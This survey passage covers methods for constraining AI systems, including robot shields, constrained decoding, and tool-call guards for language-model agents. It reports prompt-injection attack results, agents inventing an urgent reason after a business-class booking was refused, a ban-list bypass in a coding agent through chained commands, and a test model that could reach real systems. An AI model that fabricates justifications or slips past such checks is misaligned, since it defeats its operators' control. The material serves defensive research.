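Nguyen and colleagues tested two methods of choosing actions in simulated household tasks: picking up an object, finding one, and fetching one. They used one version of the policy trained mainly for success and another also trained for safety. The first method, RCD, picks the candidate action that best combines high probability under the policy with low immediate risk. The second, VICS-G, intervenes only in certain situations, such as when the policy repeats a move that has just failed. It then ranks up to 13 candidates, using a rough estimate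 of whether each one keeps the task achievable. The table gives the share of tasks completed, followed by the average safety cost, which counts events such as collisions.

| Task and policy | Policy alone | RCD | VICS-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, standard | 89.4%, cost 1.66 | 77.5%, cost 0.93 | 89.4%, cost 1.63 |
| Pick up, safety-trained | 92.5%, cost 0.40 | 85.0%, cost 0.26 | 93.1%, cost 0.34 |
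| Find, standard | 78.0%, cost 7.97 | 67.5%, cost 0.93 | 75.5%, cost 3.39 |
| Find, safety-trained | 85.0%, cost 1.12 | 81.5%, cost 0.26 | 85.0%, cost 0.86 |
| Fetch, standard | 48.8%, cost 15.05 | 30.8%, cost 2.97 | 51.2%, cost 10.78 |
| Fetch, safety-trained | 57.0%, cost 3.47 | 36.6%, cost 1.74 | 55.8%, cost 3.01 |

RCD was by far the safest by this measure, but it completed fewer tasks in every setting. Its episodes were also shorter, and its cost was low partly because it gave up. In one episode where the robot had to find an apple, the policy alone kept trying to drive forward where it was blocked, and failed at a cost of 23. RCD stopped early at a cost of 3, and VICS-G got around the obstacle and reached the apple at a cost of 11.

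The formula for RCD probably encourages quitting, because after an accident it adds a penalty to every movement but not to the action that ends the task. The results therefore show that a check on immediate risk can make a robot quit, but they are weaker evidence of how often such checks lead robots into dead ends.

The evidence that looking ahead helps is also weak. When Nguyen and colleagues switched off only the estimate of whether the task was still achievable, the differences in cost and violations were all small enough to be due to chance. In the standard "find" task, using the estimate lowered success by 3 percentage points. Most of VICS-G's advantage seems to come from its other parts, such as detecting repeated failures.

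A further version compared up to three actions once, early in each episode, by running four simulated continuations of each. On 172 fetching tasks, this raised the number completed without any safety cost from 48 to 52, while the total number completed stayed the same. The gain is encouraging but could easily be luck, and a physical robot would need a good simulator of its surroundings to use this method.

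### Hazards outside the model

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) more strictly separates ranking movements from determining which are admissible. A learned model predicts each candidate movement's progress and risk, and ranks the candidates. A fixed check based on the particular robot's shape, joints and braking distance then determines which are admissible, and the model's ranking cannot override it. In 600 simulated episodes, adding the learned ranking to the check raised the success rate by 7 percentage points.

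The robot carries out only movements that pass the check, however badly the learned model performs. Zhong and colleagues say this guarantee describes which constraints the system enforces and does not certify that the robot is physically safe. It does not cover unmodeled loads, blind spots in the sensors, or obstacles that deform.

A shield's guarantee can fail completely if the designer's model omits a possible movement. Suppose the cart in the corridor can also roll backwards, and the designer did not know this. The shield allows the robot to wait in cell 1 with the cart in cell 2, because the removal procedure kept that state as permanently safe. But the cart may roll into cell 1 if the robot waits, and the robot may hit the cart in cell 2 if it moves right, so neither action is safe. Checking the computation again would not reveal the problem, because the computation contained no mistake.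 A post-shield would have approved the same actions as a pre-shield.

A shield could at least detect when the cart does something that is impossible under the model. But in the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent wins the game as soon as that happens, because it only has to be safe in environments that fit the model. Every action then counts as winning, so the shield stops restricting the agent just when the designer has learned that the model is wrong.

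A designer can change this so the robot does something cautious instead. When no candidate passes the check, the system Zhong and colleagues propose first stops the robot, then tries to back out, then plans again, and finally asks a person to take over. Stopping is a sensible default for a robot arm in an empty room, but in the corridor, a robot that stops in cell 3 with the cart in cell 2 may be hit on the next turn.

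## Constrained output from language models and molecule generators

A shield's guarantee depends on a model of the surroundings, which may leave something out. The people who define a text format, by contrast, write down all its rules, so a program can compute exactly what the format allows a language model to write next. The effect on output quality is harder to determine, and researchers disagree about it.

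### Masking tokens

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a few punctuation marks, taken from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model gives every token a probability, and a program picks one. Constrained decoding is an action mask with tokens as the actions. It sets the probability of any token that would break a formal rule to zero and scales up the rest to add up to 1.

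Suppose a language model steers the robot Rob with commands such as {"go": "office"}, written in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. Rob may go to the office, the laboratory, the coffee shop and, in this version of the building, a main hall. The mail room is still banned.

An automaton, a simple machine that moves between states as it reads each token, keeps track of the command so far. Every command starts with the same characters, `{"go": "`, so the program can write them without running the model. The software in *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (Asadulaev, 2026) does this with any text that the format forces. The model then has to choose a place. Suppose it gives "mail" a probability of 0.891, "office" 0.1 and "main" 0.009. The mask removes "mail", which raises "office" to about 92% and "main" to about 8%. After "office",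 the format again allows only one ending, a quotation mark and a closing bracket. If a format allows brackets inside brackets, the program must also track which ones are still open.

The format's rules apply to symbols such as brackets and place names, but the model's tokens don't always match those symbols. One token may contain both a quotation mark and a closing bracket, while "laboratory" may take three tokens. The program has to work out which tokens fit at every point, and Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, call this hard to do efficiently. In Asadulaev's comparison, storing the answers in tables took up to 1.5 gigabytes for one grammar, while recomputing them took 3 megabytes. Enforcing a format now adds little delay. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that enforcing JSON slowed two models by a factor of 1.05 to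 1.27.

For formats like these, the program can quickly check whether a partial text still has a valid ending. The mask is therefore exact, unlike the ones for delivery routes, and the model cannot produce a partial text that has no valid ending. A length limit can still cut off the output halfway through a command.

### How masking changes the choice

Now suppose the vocabulary has no token for "mail" or "main", only "mai", which the model can continue with "l room" or "n hall". The model's probabilities for whole commands are the same as before, so "mai" gets 0.9. The mask permits "mai" because the permitted name "main hall" begins with it. The mask then removes "l room", so Rob goes to the main hall.

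| Method | Main hall | Office | Mail room |
|---|---|---|---|
| One free attempt | 0.9% | 10% | 89.1% |
| Free attempts until one is permitted | 8.3% | 91.7% | 0% |
| Masking, with "mail" and "main" as tokens | 8.3% | 91.7% | 0% |
| Masking, with "mai" as a token | 90% | 10% | 0% |

Generate-and-test, in the second row, keeps the model's relative preferences among the permitted places but needs about nine attempts per command. Masking with "mai" usually sends Rob to a place the model rated very unlikely. Every command is valid in both cases.

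Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, named this distortion and worked out what a decoder would need to avoid it. The correct probability of each token is proportional to

(model's probability of the token) × *c*,

where *c* is the chance that the model, writing freely after that token, would finish with a well-formed text. For "mai", *c* is 0.01, and for "office" it is 1. Masking replaces every *c* above zero with 1. It checks whether a valid ending exists but ignores how likely the model is to write it. Computing *c* exactly is impractical, because it depends on the model's probabilities for every possible continuation.

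Park and colleagues show the effect with a grammar that accepts 17 five-bit strings, 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. They asked a language model, Mixtral, for a binary string ending in 1. It complied about 90% of the time without the grammar but only 30% with it. Whenever it began with 0, the mask forced it to continue to 00000. For a model that assigns equal probability to all 17 strings, *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) calculates that masking produces 00000 half the time, when it should appear once in 17.

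*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking never lowers the probability of a valid answer, given the same prompt and the same preceding reasoning. At each step the program divides the probabilities of the permitted tokens by their total, which is at most 1, so none of them can fall. In the table, if the office is the right destination, masking with "mai" gets it right 10% of the time, as often as one free attempt, while repeated free attempts get it right 92% of the time. Masking therefore looks harmful only when it replaces repeated attempts.

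### Correcting the distortion

Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts with ordinary masking and revises its estimates of *c* after each output. Suppose the first command sends Rob to the main hall. After "mai", the model gave 99% of the probability to the banned "l room", so the program lowers its estimate of *c* for "mai" from 1 to 0.01. The next command then has only an 8% chance of sending Rob to the main hall. In longer texts the lost probability is spread over many branches, which the program has to find one output at a time. Its estimates never fall below the true values and approach them as the number of outputs grows.

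This can take a very long time. The researchers drew 2,000 outputs for each of 36 problems, most of which asked for a short program, and on some problems the output was hardly any closer to the target by the end. ASAp wrote a correct program 1,588 times on one problem, compared with 12 times for masking, but 69 times on another, compared with 363 for masking. It was correct more often than masking on one of the two families of programming problems and less often on the other. Matching the model's own probabilities helps only if the model gives correct answers high probability, and masking sometimes produces correct answers by luck.

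Later methods are compromises that need less computation. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) treats masking and ASAp as versions of one algorithm that differ in how far they back up after an error. Masking goes back one token, and ASAp starts again. The paper's own method goes back a random distance, usually to a recent point where the model's prediction was uncertain. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask on and rewards it for the quality of complete outputs.

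Another approach makes valid text more probable before the mask applies. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) has the model write an unconstrained draft, then produce the constrained answer with the draft in view. The share of school maths problems that a small model answered both correctly and in valid JSON rose from 15.2% to 39.0%.

### Does a required format make reasoning worse?

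Most people who use constrained decoding care more about correct answers than about probabilities. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared free text with several ways of requiring a format and found that stricter formats generally made reasoning worse. GPT-4o mini, for instance, solved 94.6% of a set of school maths problems in free text, 91.7% with a fixed list of fields, and 87.0% in JSON mode, which makes the model return valid JSON.

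Some of the damage came from the order of the fields. In one task, joining the last letters of several names, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model answered before reasoning. But JSON mode often helped in classification tasks, where the model chooses from a list. Tam and colleagues suggest it helped by narrowing the possible answers.

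In a rebuttal, *Say What You Mean*, Will Kurt points out that one of the JSON-mode prompts told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. With better prompts, the same Llama model scored slightly higher with constraints on all three reasoning tasks: 78% against 77% on school maths, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on tracking shuffled objects. Kurt's employer, .txt, builds constrained-decoding software and so has an interest in this result, but it mostly held up when an outsider reran the tests in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*. The outsider made the prompts more alike, which put free output slightly ahead on school maths, but still concluded that constrained output was about as good or better on these tasks.

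Two studies from 2026 separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models with four formats. In the six models with public weights, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it with the mask lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Verma found nearly the opposite in three models. The table gives the percentage of maths problems solved. Verma's rows cover school problems, and those of Lee and colleagues cover harder competition problems.

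| Study and model | Free answer | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma, Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| Verma, gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Verma, Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |
| Lee and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | 74.9 | 68.4 |
| Lee and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.8 | 92.9 | 94.8 |

The theorem that masking cannot make a valid answer less likely counts malformed answers as wrong, so it can still hold despite Llama's 25-point drop. If the prompt stays the same, a drop this large must come from malformed answers that still earned a mark, unless the software was at fault or a length limit cut answers short. For example, a model might reason in plain text before opening the first bracket. A lenient marker would accept that answer, but masking prevents the model from writing the reasoning. Lee and colleagues did mark leniently, using a language model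 to judge the maths answers. How much masking appears to hurt therefore depends partly on how researchers treat malformed answers.

Nguyen and colleagues counted malformed answers as wrong and found that constrained output matched or beat unconstrained output when the prompt and expected format were the same. The biggest gains, up to 17.4 points, came from rules about the answer itself, such as requiring exactly four letters. These rules give the decoder information about the answer, so those gains are not evidence that enforcing JSON helps models reason.

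The drop in performance when a model is asked for a specific format may come from shorter reasoning. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of formatted answers were shorter than the same model's free-form answers. The drop is not inevitable, since three of the four commercial models they tested lost almost no performance when asked for a format and often did better.

One of those three, GPT-5.4 nano, still did very badly when a mask enforced XML, another data format. It solved about 30% of the competition problems, compared with about 86% when it was only asked for XML and 88.9% in free text. It wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training in structured output covered JSON and did not carry over to XML. Their XML grammar also banned the signs < and > inside the text, so the model could not write "x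 < 3" in a solution. This ban can't fully explain the drop, because an older model scored 86.7% under the same grammar, but a grammar can easily exclude something useful by accident in this way.

### Leaving room to reason

A language model does a limited amount of computation per token, so a grammar that permits only a short final answer also limits how much the model can compute before answering. *CRANE* (2025) proves that very restrictive grammars impose this limit and that adding suitable rules for intermediate reasoning removes it. Its decoder, which constrains the formal parts of the output but not the reasoning, gained up to 10 points on two symbolic reasoning tests.

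In the simplest version of this idea, the model answers freely and a second call puts the answer into the required format. In Lee and colleagues' tests, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2, but it used about twice as many tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) does the same in one pass by switching the mask on when the model produces a chosen token, which adds only 5 to 20 tokens. Switching it on too early cuts off the reasoning, which lowered accuracy on school maths by over 30%.

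Rules for program code concern both how a program looks and whether it works. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) builds a mask from the type rules of the language TypeScript, which forbid, for example, using a piece of text where the program needs a number. The mask more than halved compilation errors and increased the number of programs that worked correctly. A JSON mask has no such connection to the task, and Verma found that forcing valid JSON on two models that already wrote it did not make their tool calls more correct.

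### Two notations for molecules

Chemists also use language models to propose new molecules, and can choose between a notation that allows mistakes and one that doesn't. The older notation, SMILES, dates from 1988 and represents a molecule as a line of text. Ethanol is CCO, for two carbon atoms and an oxygen. Brackets mark side branches, and a pair of matching digits marks the two atoms that close a ring.

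Many strings of SMILES symbols do not represent a molecule. *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?* (2025) gives the example CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1=C(=O)O), which is aspirin with two mistakes. The string has an extra closing bracket, and the extra = before the last group gives five bonds to each of the two carbon atoms it joins, when carbon can form only four.

SELFIES is a newer notation in which every string decodes to a molecule. According to *Molecular graph representations and SELFIES*, an article by its developers, this holds even for random strings. The decoder tracks how many more bonds each atom can form. If a string specifies a double bond to fluorine, which can form only one bond, the decoder makes a single bond instead. It skips symbols it can't use at all. Like the knapsack decoder, it makes the encoding sound, but it enforces only the bonding rules, so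 the molecule may still be unstable or poisonous.

In *Invalid SMILES are beneficial rather than detrimental to chemical language models*, Skinnider (2024) trained 90 models on SMILES and 90 on SELFIES to generate molecules resembling their training data. In the main comparison, the SELFIES models always produced a valid molecule, while the SMILES models did so 90.2% of the time. But after Skinnider discarded the invalid strings, the SMILES molecules resembled the training set more closely than the SELFIES molecules did. This advantage was largest for the SMILES models that produced the most invalid strings.

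The models had assigned low probability to the invalid strings, so discarding them also removed many poor candidates. To check that this caused the improvement, Skinnider decoded strings from the SELFIES models under a rule that let carbon form five bonds, then discarded the impossible molecules. The remaining molecules matched the training set better than those the normal decoder produced from the same models. Removing all the bonding limits before discarding impossible molecules improved the match further.

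The normal decoder had been turning those mistakes into valid but odd molecules, with too few aromatic rings (the especially stable kind found in benzene) and too many other rings. The bias also affected how well the models explored. Skinnider trained models on 100,000 molecules from a database of all the roughly 975 million small drug-like molecules of a certain kind, then drew 100 million strings from each model. The SMILES models produced fewer valid molecules but found more of the database, because many of the SELFIES molecules lay outside it.

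Testing takes little computation here. A SMILES model whose output is 90% valid generates about 1.11 strings for each valid molecule, and an ordinary processor checks a million strings in seven and a half minutes.

### Replies and other explanations

Later studies have also found SELFIES molecules less realistic, but some attribute this to the notation itself. *Bidirectional reinforcement learning neural network for constrained molecular design* points out that SELFIES is harder to learn because a symbol can change its meaning, standing for a number instead of an atom when it follows one that opens a branch or ring. For the same reason, SELFIES does not meet Koziel and Michalewicz's condition that small changes in an expression should make small changes in the solution. *PROFIS*, a system for designing drug candidates, produced strained rings and badly assembled aromatic systems with SELFIES.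 Its developers think this is partly because SMILES marks aromatic atoms with lowercase letters, while SELFIES spells out alternating single and double bonds.

These explanations probably account for part of the gap between the notations, since Skinnider's SELFIES models generally still performed worse than the SMILES models even with all bonding limits removed. But these explanations can't account for the improvement from relaxing the limits, because the models used SELFIES both before and after.

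A more serious objection is that discarding invalid output works only if the generator follows the rules fairly well. *Representing Molecules with Algebraic Data Types* (2025) argues that a program proposing raw characters at random would spend most of its time rediscovering the grammar. It recommends permitting only valid strings or using a generator that respects the grammar. The earlier comparison applies here too, but with the share of feasible candidates near zero instead of 90%. Skinnider also accepts that SELFIES suits some uses, including inverse design, the search for a molecule with a desired property.

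*How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?* repairs an invalid SMILES string by converting it into SELFIES and back. A user who asks for a molecule that fits a description therefore always gets a valid molecule. If Skinnider is right, though, the repaired molecules are the least trustworthy, so it would make sense to label them as repaired.

### Mistakes as a warning

A generator that has learned from valid examples breaks the rules mostly where it is unsure or has also gone wrong in other ways, whereas a random generator's violations are unrelated to its other faults. Suppose a trained model writes 1,000 strings, of which 900 are sensible and 100 are bad. If 5% of the sensible strings and 55% of the bad ones are invalid, 90% of all the strings are valid. Repairing the invalid strings leaves 100 bad molecules in 1,000. Discarding them leaves 45 in 900, which halves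 the share of bad molecules from 10% to 5%.

Masking text loses the same information. When Rob's model writes "mai" and the mask removes "l room", the finished command doesn't show that the model gave its ending a probability of only 1%. But the program that applies the mask has this number at every step, so it could record how much probability it removes and, when the amount is large, start again or ask a person. ASAp already stores these amounts to correct its later outputs.

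Such a record would be less reliable for a model trained with the mask on. When masking is done correctly, the removed actions produce no training updates, so the probability the model gives to forbidden tokens may no longer be a good indication of whether it has gone wrong.

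## Restricting what language-model agents can do

A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to a program that carries out some of what it writes. The model writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives a value for each of the tool's arguments. For example, a call might name a flight-booking tool and give the values Toronto, Chicago and business class. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads before writing its next call.

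### Where a constraint can enter

Suppose a company bans business-class travel and wants its booking agent to comply. The developer can put the ban in any of five places.

| Place | What the developer does | What this excludes | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Tells the model not to book business class | Nothing | Book business class |
| Choice of tokens | Gives "business" zero probability as a value for the travel class | Writing that value in a call | Get the same ticket through a different tool |
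| Check on each call | Refuses to run business-class bookings | Any call that the check rejects | Propose such calls, and run any that the check wrongly accepts |
| Set of tools | Offers only a tool that books economy class | Booking business class with that tool | Use a more general tool, such as a web browser, if it has one |
| Permissions of the machine | Gives the agent an account that cannot buy business-class tickets | Buying one with that account, whatever the agent writes | Keep trying, or use another account |

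A ban in the prompt makes an action less likely but still possible. In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used simulated tools to test a prompt that ranked safety above finishing the task. With that prompt, GPT-4 did something unsafe in 16% of runs, down from 22%, and GPT-3.5 did so in 7%, down from 32%. Both models are old, so the exact figures are out of date.

Restricting the agent's tools or the machine it runs on is more reliable but often too crude. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gives the example of an agent that compiles bibliographies and may only use entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. If the agent can run any code, it can write an invented entry into the file. A sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a program can reach, doesn't prevent this, because real and invented entries go into the same permitted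 file. The developer could instead give the agent only one tool, which fetches an entry from DBLP and writes it to the file. This excludes invented entries, but the agent can no longer write code to sort or filter the results and has to read them one by one.

### Proposing plans and checking them

Many designs let the model propose any plan and then test it. An early example is LLM-Modulo, which Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues proposed in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). A language model writes a complete plan, and separate programs called critics check it. If a critic finds a fault, the model gets feedback and tries again. The feedback can be a simple rejection, one mistake, or a list of all the mistakes. Every plan the system outputs is feasible according to the critics' model of the problem, but the system can only find plans that the language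 model generates.

Only about 12% of GPT-4's plans for standard test problems were valid at the time. In the blocks world, GPT-4 alone solved about a third of the problems, and feedback from a plan checker raised the share to 82% within 15 rounds. If each attempt had had an independent one-in-three chance of success, 15 more attempts would have solved nearly all the problems, so the failures must have been concentrated on particular problems. When the actions and objects had misleading names, feedback raised the share to only about 10%.

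Kambhampati and colleagues also found that language models were poor at checking their own answers. In a graph-colouring task, GPT-4 did worse when it checked its work, because it rejected some correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones.

The claim in the paper's title no longer holds for the strongest models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports valid plans of more than 200 steps. It also repeats the test with obscure names. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not recognize four types of problem under the new names, but across those four it failed only seven of the tasks it had solved before. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of a set of planning problems without help from a planner, and GPT-5 mini solved 77%.

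Smaller models still fail often. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), plans for using tools were still invalid after one chance to repair them in 23% of turns for gpt-oss-20b, 19% for Qwen3-32B and 4% for GPT-5 mini. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found that the choice of model mattered more than the prompting strategy or the agent's design, although it included some old and small models. The names used in a problem can still matter too. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed the facts in blocks-world problems without otherwise changing the problems, and the share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40%. They limited the length of the model's answers, which may have lowered both figures.

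A plan can be valid but poor. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* compares plans written by language models with plans found by a search program. On tasks where the language models never produced an invalid plan, the search program succeeded 9.8 percentage points more often. Many of the language models' valid plans had unnecessary steps or had steps in the wrong order.

### Checking each call against a proved policy

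A customer-service agent cannot write its whole plan in advance, because it doesn't know what the customer will say. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks each tool call just before it runs. A call goes ahead only if at least one permit in the policy covers it, it meets every requirement that applies, no prohibition applies, and the check runs without an error. If a fact is missing, the system rejects the call.

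For example, an online shop's agent can exchange an item only if the order belongs to the customer and the customer has confirmed that exact exchange. The check takes these facts from the shop's database and a log of earlier events, so the agent can't get around the rule by writing that the customer agreed. An attacker also can't get around it by hiding such a statement in text the agent reads.

The policies are programs in Lean, a language that can also express and check mathematical proofs. Sankar and colleagues proved that the check always reaches the decision that the policy's formal meaning requires. The proof can't show that the policy matches the company's written rules. A language model drafted the translation of those rules into Lean and people corrected it by hand, so a rule that both overlooked would not be applied in any decision.

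The researchers tested the system with five Qwen models of different sizes on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop, an airline and a phone company. Without the check, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls in 28 of 1,390 conversations, and with it they carried out none. The check stopped 1,702 calls in two sets of conversations, but not all of these would have done harm. It blocked 164 of them only because they broke one of two rules that were stricter than the benchmark's policy.

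A separate test, DTap, measures how agents respond to attacks that either give them a harmful instruction directly or hide it in material they read. The check reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and of hidden ones from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the researchers had allowed the agents only to read records, not change them, so the share of legitimate tasks they completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Only the phone company's tasks, which rarely required changing records, show the check's effect without this limitation. In those tasks, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, and the agents completed as many legitimate tasks as before.

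The check also does not control what the agent writes to the customer. Some attacks in the customer-service and travel tasks did their harm entirely through the reply, and these still succeeded 30.2% of the time, compared with 41.0% without the check.

### What happens after a refusal

An agent often repeats a blocked call if it is told only that the call did not run. On τ²-bench, agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the check and 68.9% when it refused calls without explanation. When Sankar and colleagues also told the agent which rule it had broken and gave it a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation, it completed 70.9%, and the remaining difference from 72.7% could be due to chance. Compared with unexplained refusals, this feedback reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. It also raised the share of cases in which agents later met the missing requirement and carried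 out the action from 5.5% to 9.1%. Most refused actions were still never carried out, which was the right outcome for many of them.

The researchers also had Lean search for a correction without the language model. Suppose an account has spent 60 of its budget of 100. If the agent tries to spend another 70, Lean can propose 40 instead and prove that the policy permits it. This form of repair also needs a rule for which changes preserve what the user wanted, because a payment of 40 would not cover a bill of 70.

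Of 1,613 refusals, 252 came from a wrong argument value, and Lean found a permitted correction for 88 of these, typically in two milliseconds. Most of the corrections sent a refund back to the original payment method. The search ran only on recorded conversations, so nobody knows how often the agents would have completed the task if given the corrections.

### Removing unsafe calls during generation

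*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) enforces rules while the model is still writing a tool call. Its example is a travel manual that requires the agent to check the distance before any booking, bans flights under 500 kilometres, and allows business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. Without enforcement, agents often invented an urgent reason after the booking tool rejected their request.

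Before the agent starts, a language model translates the manual into formal rules. A program then solves a game between the agent and its environment, as in the construction of other shields, to determine which tools are unsafe at each point and which would bring the task closer to completion. Ending the task counts as unsafe until the agent has made the booking, although the system lifts this restriction after a set number of calls.

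The study compared two ways of using this information. The "prompt shield" checks each finished call. If the call breaks a rule, the shield blocks it, quotes the rule and suggests a permitted call. The "token shield" also acts while the model is writing the call. It gives unsafe tool names and argument values zero probability and makes the tokens of helpful calls more likely.

The token shield restricts each argument separately, so it does not exclude every unsafe call. Suppose the rules allow flights from Toronto to Chicago and from Boston to Montreal, but not from Toronto to Montreal. Toronto is a permitted origin and Montreal a permitted destination, so the model can still write the forbidden combination. Anand and colleagues therefore also check the finished call.

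The table shows how often an agent completed a task correctly in all five attempts, averaged over four sets of tasks from the MANTRA benchmark.

| Agent | No shield | Prompt shield | Token shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 21% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 56% | 48% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 47% | 60% | 49% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 31% | 62% | 49% |

Llama often did not follow the written advice and repeated calls that the shield had just blocked, so it gained most from the token shield. The other three models did better on average with advice alone. The token shield's changes to the probabilities may have disrupted the text they generated, much as other token masks can distort a model's choices. Anand and colleagues also switched off a setting that normally stops the model from choosing very unlikely tokens, but only for the token shield, and this flaw in the comparison may explain part of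 the gap.

Advice also seems to explain much of the advantage over older systems. In one task, a rule-based system called AgentSpec blocked a business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting economy class, and in 5 of those runs the agent never booked a flight. DynaGuard, which uses a language model as the judge, blocked 50 calls in a row in one run, including harmless searches, because it had misread the manual.

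### A second model inside the shield

MENTOR's rules refer to exact events, such as "the distance is under 500 kilometres", but tools often reply in ordinary prose. A second language model, the labeler, reads the task and these replies and translates them into events. If the labeler makes a mistake, the shield still applies its rules correctly, but to the wrong facts.

The choice of labeler made a large difference in one of the four sets of tasks but hardly any in the shop tasks. In the set where it mattered, Qwen3 succeeded in all three attempts on 80% of the tasks when GPT-4.1 was the labeler. With any of five open models not specially trained for labeling, this fell to between 2% and 7%, well below its results with no shield. With a small model that the researchers had trained to imitate GPT-4.1, it was 68%.

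The first translation, from the manual into rules, also needs a strong model. On a set of office tasks, Qwen3 succeeded in all three attempts 64% of the time when Claude Opus 5 had written the rules, and 34% of the time when Qwen3.8 had. Excluding a tool call is therefore only as reliable as two language models' reading of English. LEANGUARD relies less on that reading because it takes its facts from a database, but it still needs something to decide whether a customer's reply counts as consent. In the experiments, another language model made that decision and was sometimes wrong.

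### Filtering before or after the search

An agent can also search through many possible plans before it acts. Constraints-of-Thought, by Alrashedy and colleagues, drops invalid actions before they enter the search tree. A language model writes both the candidate actions and the constraints. It turns a user's strategy into pairs of an aim and a rule, such as "reinforce the border" and "place five troops on territory A". An ordinary program then checks each candidate against the rule.

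The researchers compared this with filtering the candidates after generating them, using GPT-4.1 and the same number of candidates. In each of 100 examples, the task was to place troops at the start of the board game Risk as a player had described. The score measured how far the troops would have to move to match the player's real placement, so lower is better. Filtering early lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.75 and the time per example from 13.6 to 9.8 seconds. Late filtering often failed because a plan broke a constraint near the beginning, which wasted the work on the rest of the plan.

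Early filtering does more damage if the constraint is wrong. Alrashedy and colleagues warn of over-pruning, in which an overly strict rule removes good actions before the search can evaluate them. When they changed the number of troops in up to 30% of the constraints, the results got worse gradually. This suggests that the system tolerates small numerical errors, but the test did not include rules that completely ban the territory the plan should target. The system also checks the finished plan and deletes any action that breaks a rule, but it does not replan, so a later action may depend on a deleted one.

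### Fixing the flow of data in advance

The main danger for an agent that reads email or web pages is that somebody else's text will change what it does. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), has the agent write its program of tool calls before it reads any of this text. If the user asks the agent to summarize a web page and send the summary to a colleague, nothing on the page can add another call. The page can still influence the summary, so CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and can restrict where it goes.

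Elba, a system by Zhou and colleagues, lets the agent read data and then write more code, which CaMeL's design does not allow. Every program the agent writes must pass a type check before it runs. In the bibliography example, the function that writes to the file accepts only values of a type called Trusted, and the agent can obtain such a value only by fetching an entry from DBLP. The agent can use any code to sort and filter these entries, but it cannot convert its own text to the Trusted type.

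The model can still write a forbidden program, so the type check is a test. But no program that passes it can put an invented entry in the file, provided the library offers no other way to create a Trusted value. As with King's wrapped integers, everyone who edits the library has to avoid adding one. In a trial, an ordinary agent with a web search tool got details wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations, while Elba made no such errors in 925.

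For messages and web pages, Elba uses labels that record where data came from. When the agent reads a page from an untrusted site, it loses permission to do things that the site's owner should not be able to trigger. These data-flow rules also block many harmless actions. Zhou and colleagues gave four recent models 21 workplace messaging tasks each. Elba completed 64 of the 84 tasks without the rules and 37 with them. CaMeL completed 61 without its own rules and 20 with them.

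No ordinary attack in the test succeeded against either system, even with the rules switched off. The researchers therefore simulated a worst case, in which part of the agent obeyed any instruction it found in the data. In that case, the rules reduced the success rate of 2,940 attacks on Elba from 30% to zero, but they also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 73% to 44%. Whether the protection justifies that loss depends on how likely such a takeover is and what the agent controls. A developer could reduce the loss by letting the agent ask a person to approve a blocked action.

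### Exclusions that were not there

A restriction can fail when the program that enforces it interprets an action differently from the machine that carries it out. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lets users list banned commands. According to Zhou and colleagues, a fault in March 2026 caused it to check only the first part of a combined command against this list. The agent could therefore run a banned command if another command came before it, even though the user's settings still showed the ban.

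A restriction can also be missing. Suppose a company is testing whether a model can break into computer systems. The company tells the model that everything it can reach is part of a simulation, but someone has mistakenly left the test machine connected to the internet. The model could then break into a real organisation's systems while following its instructions.

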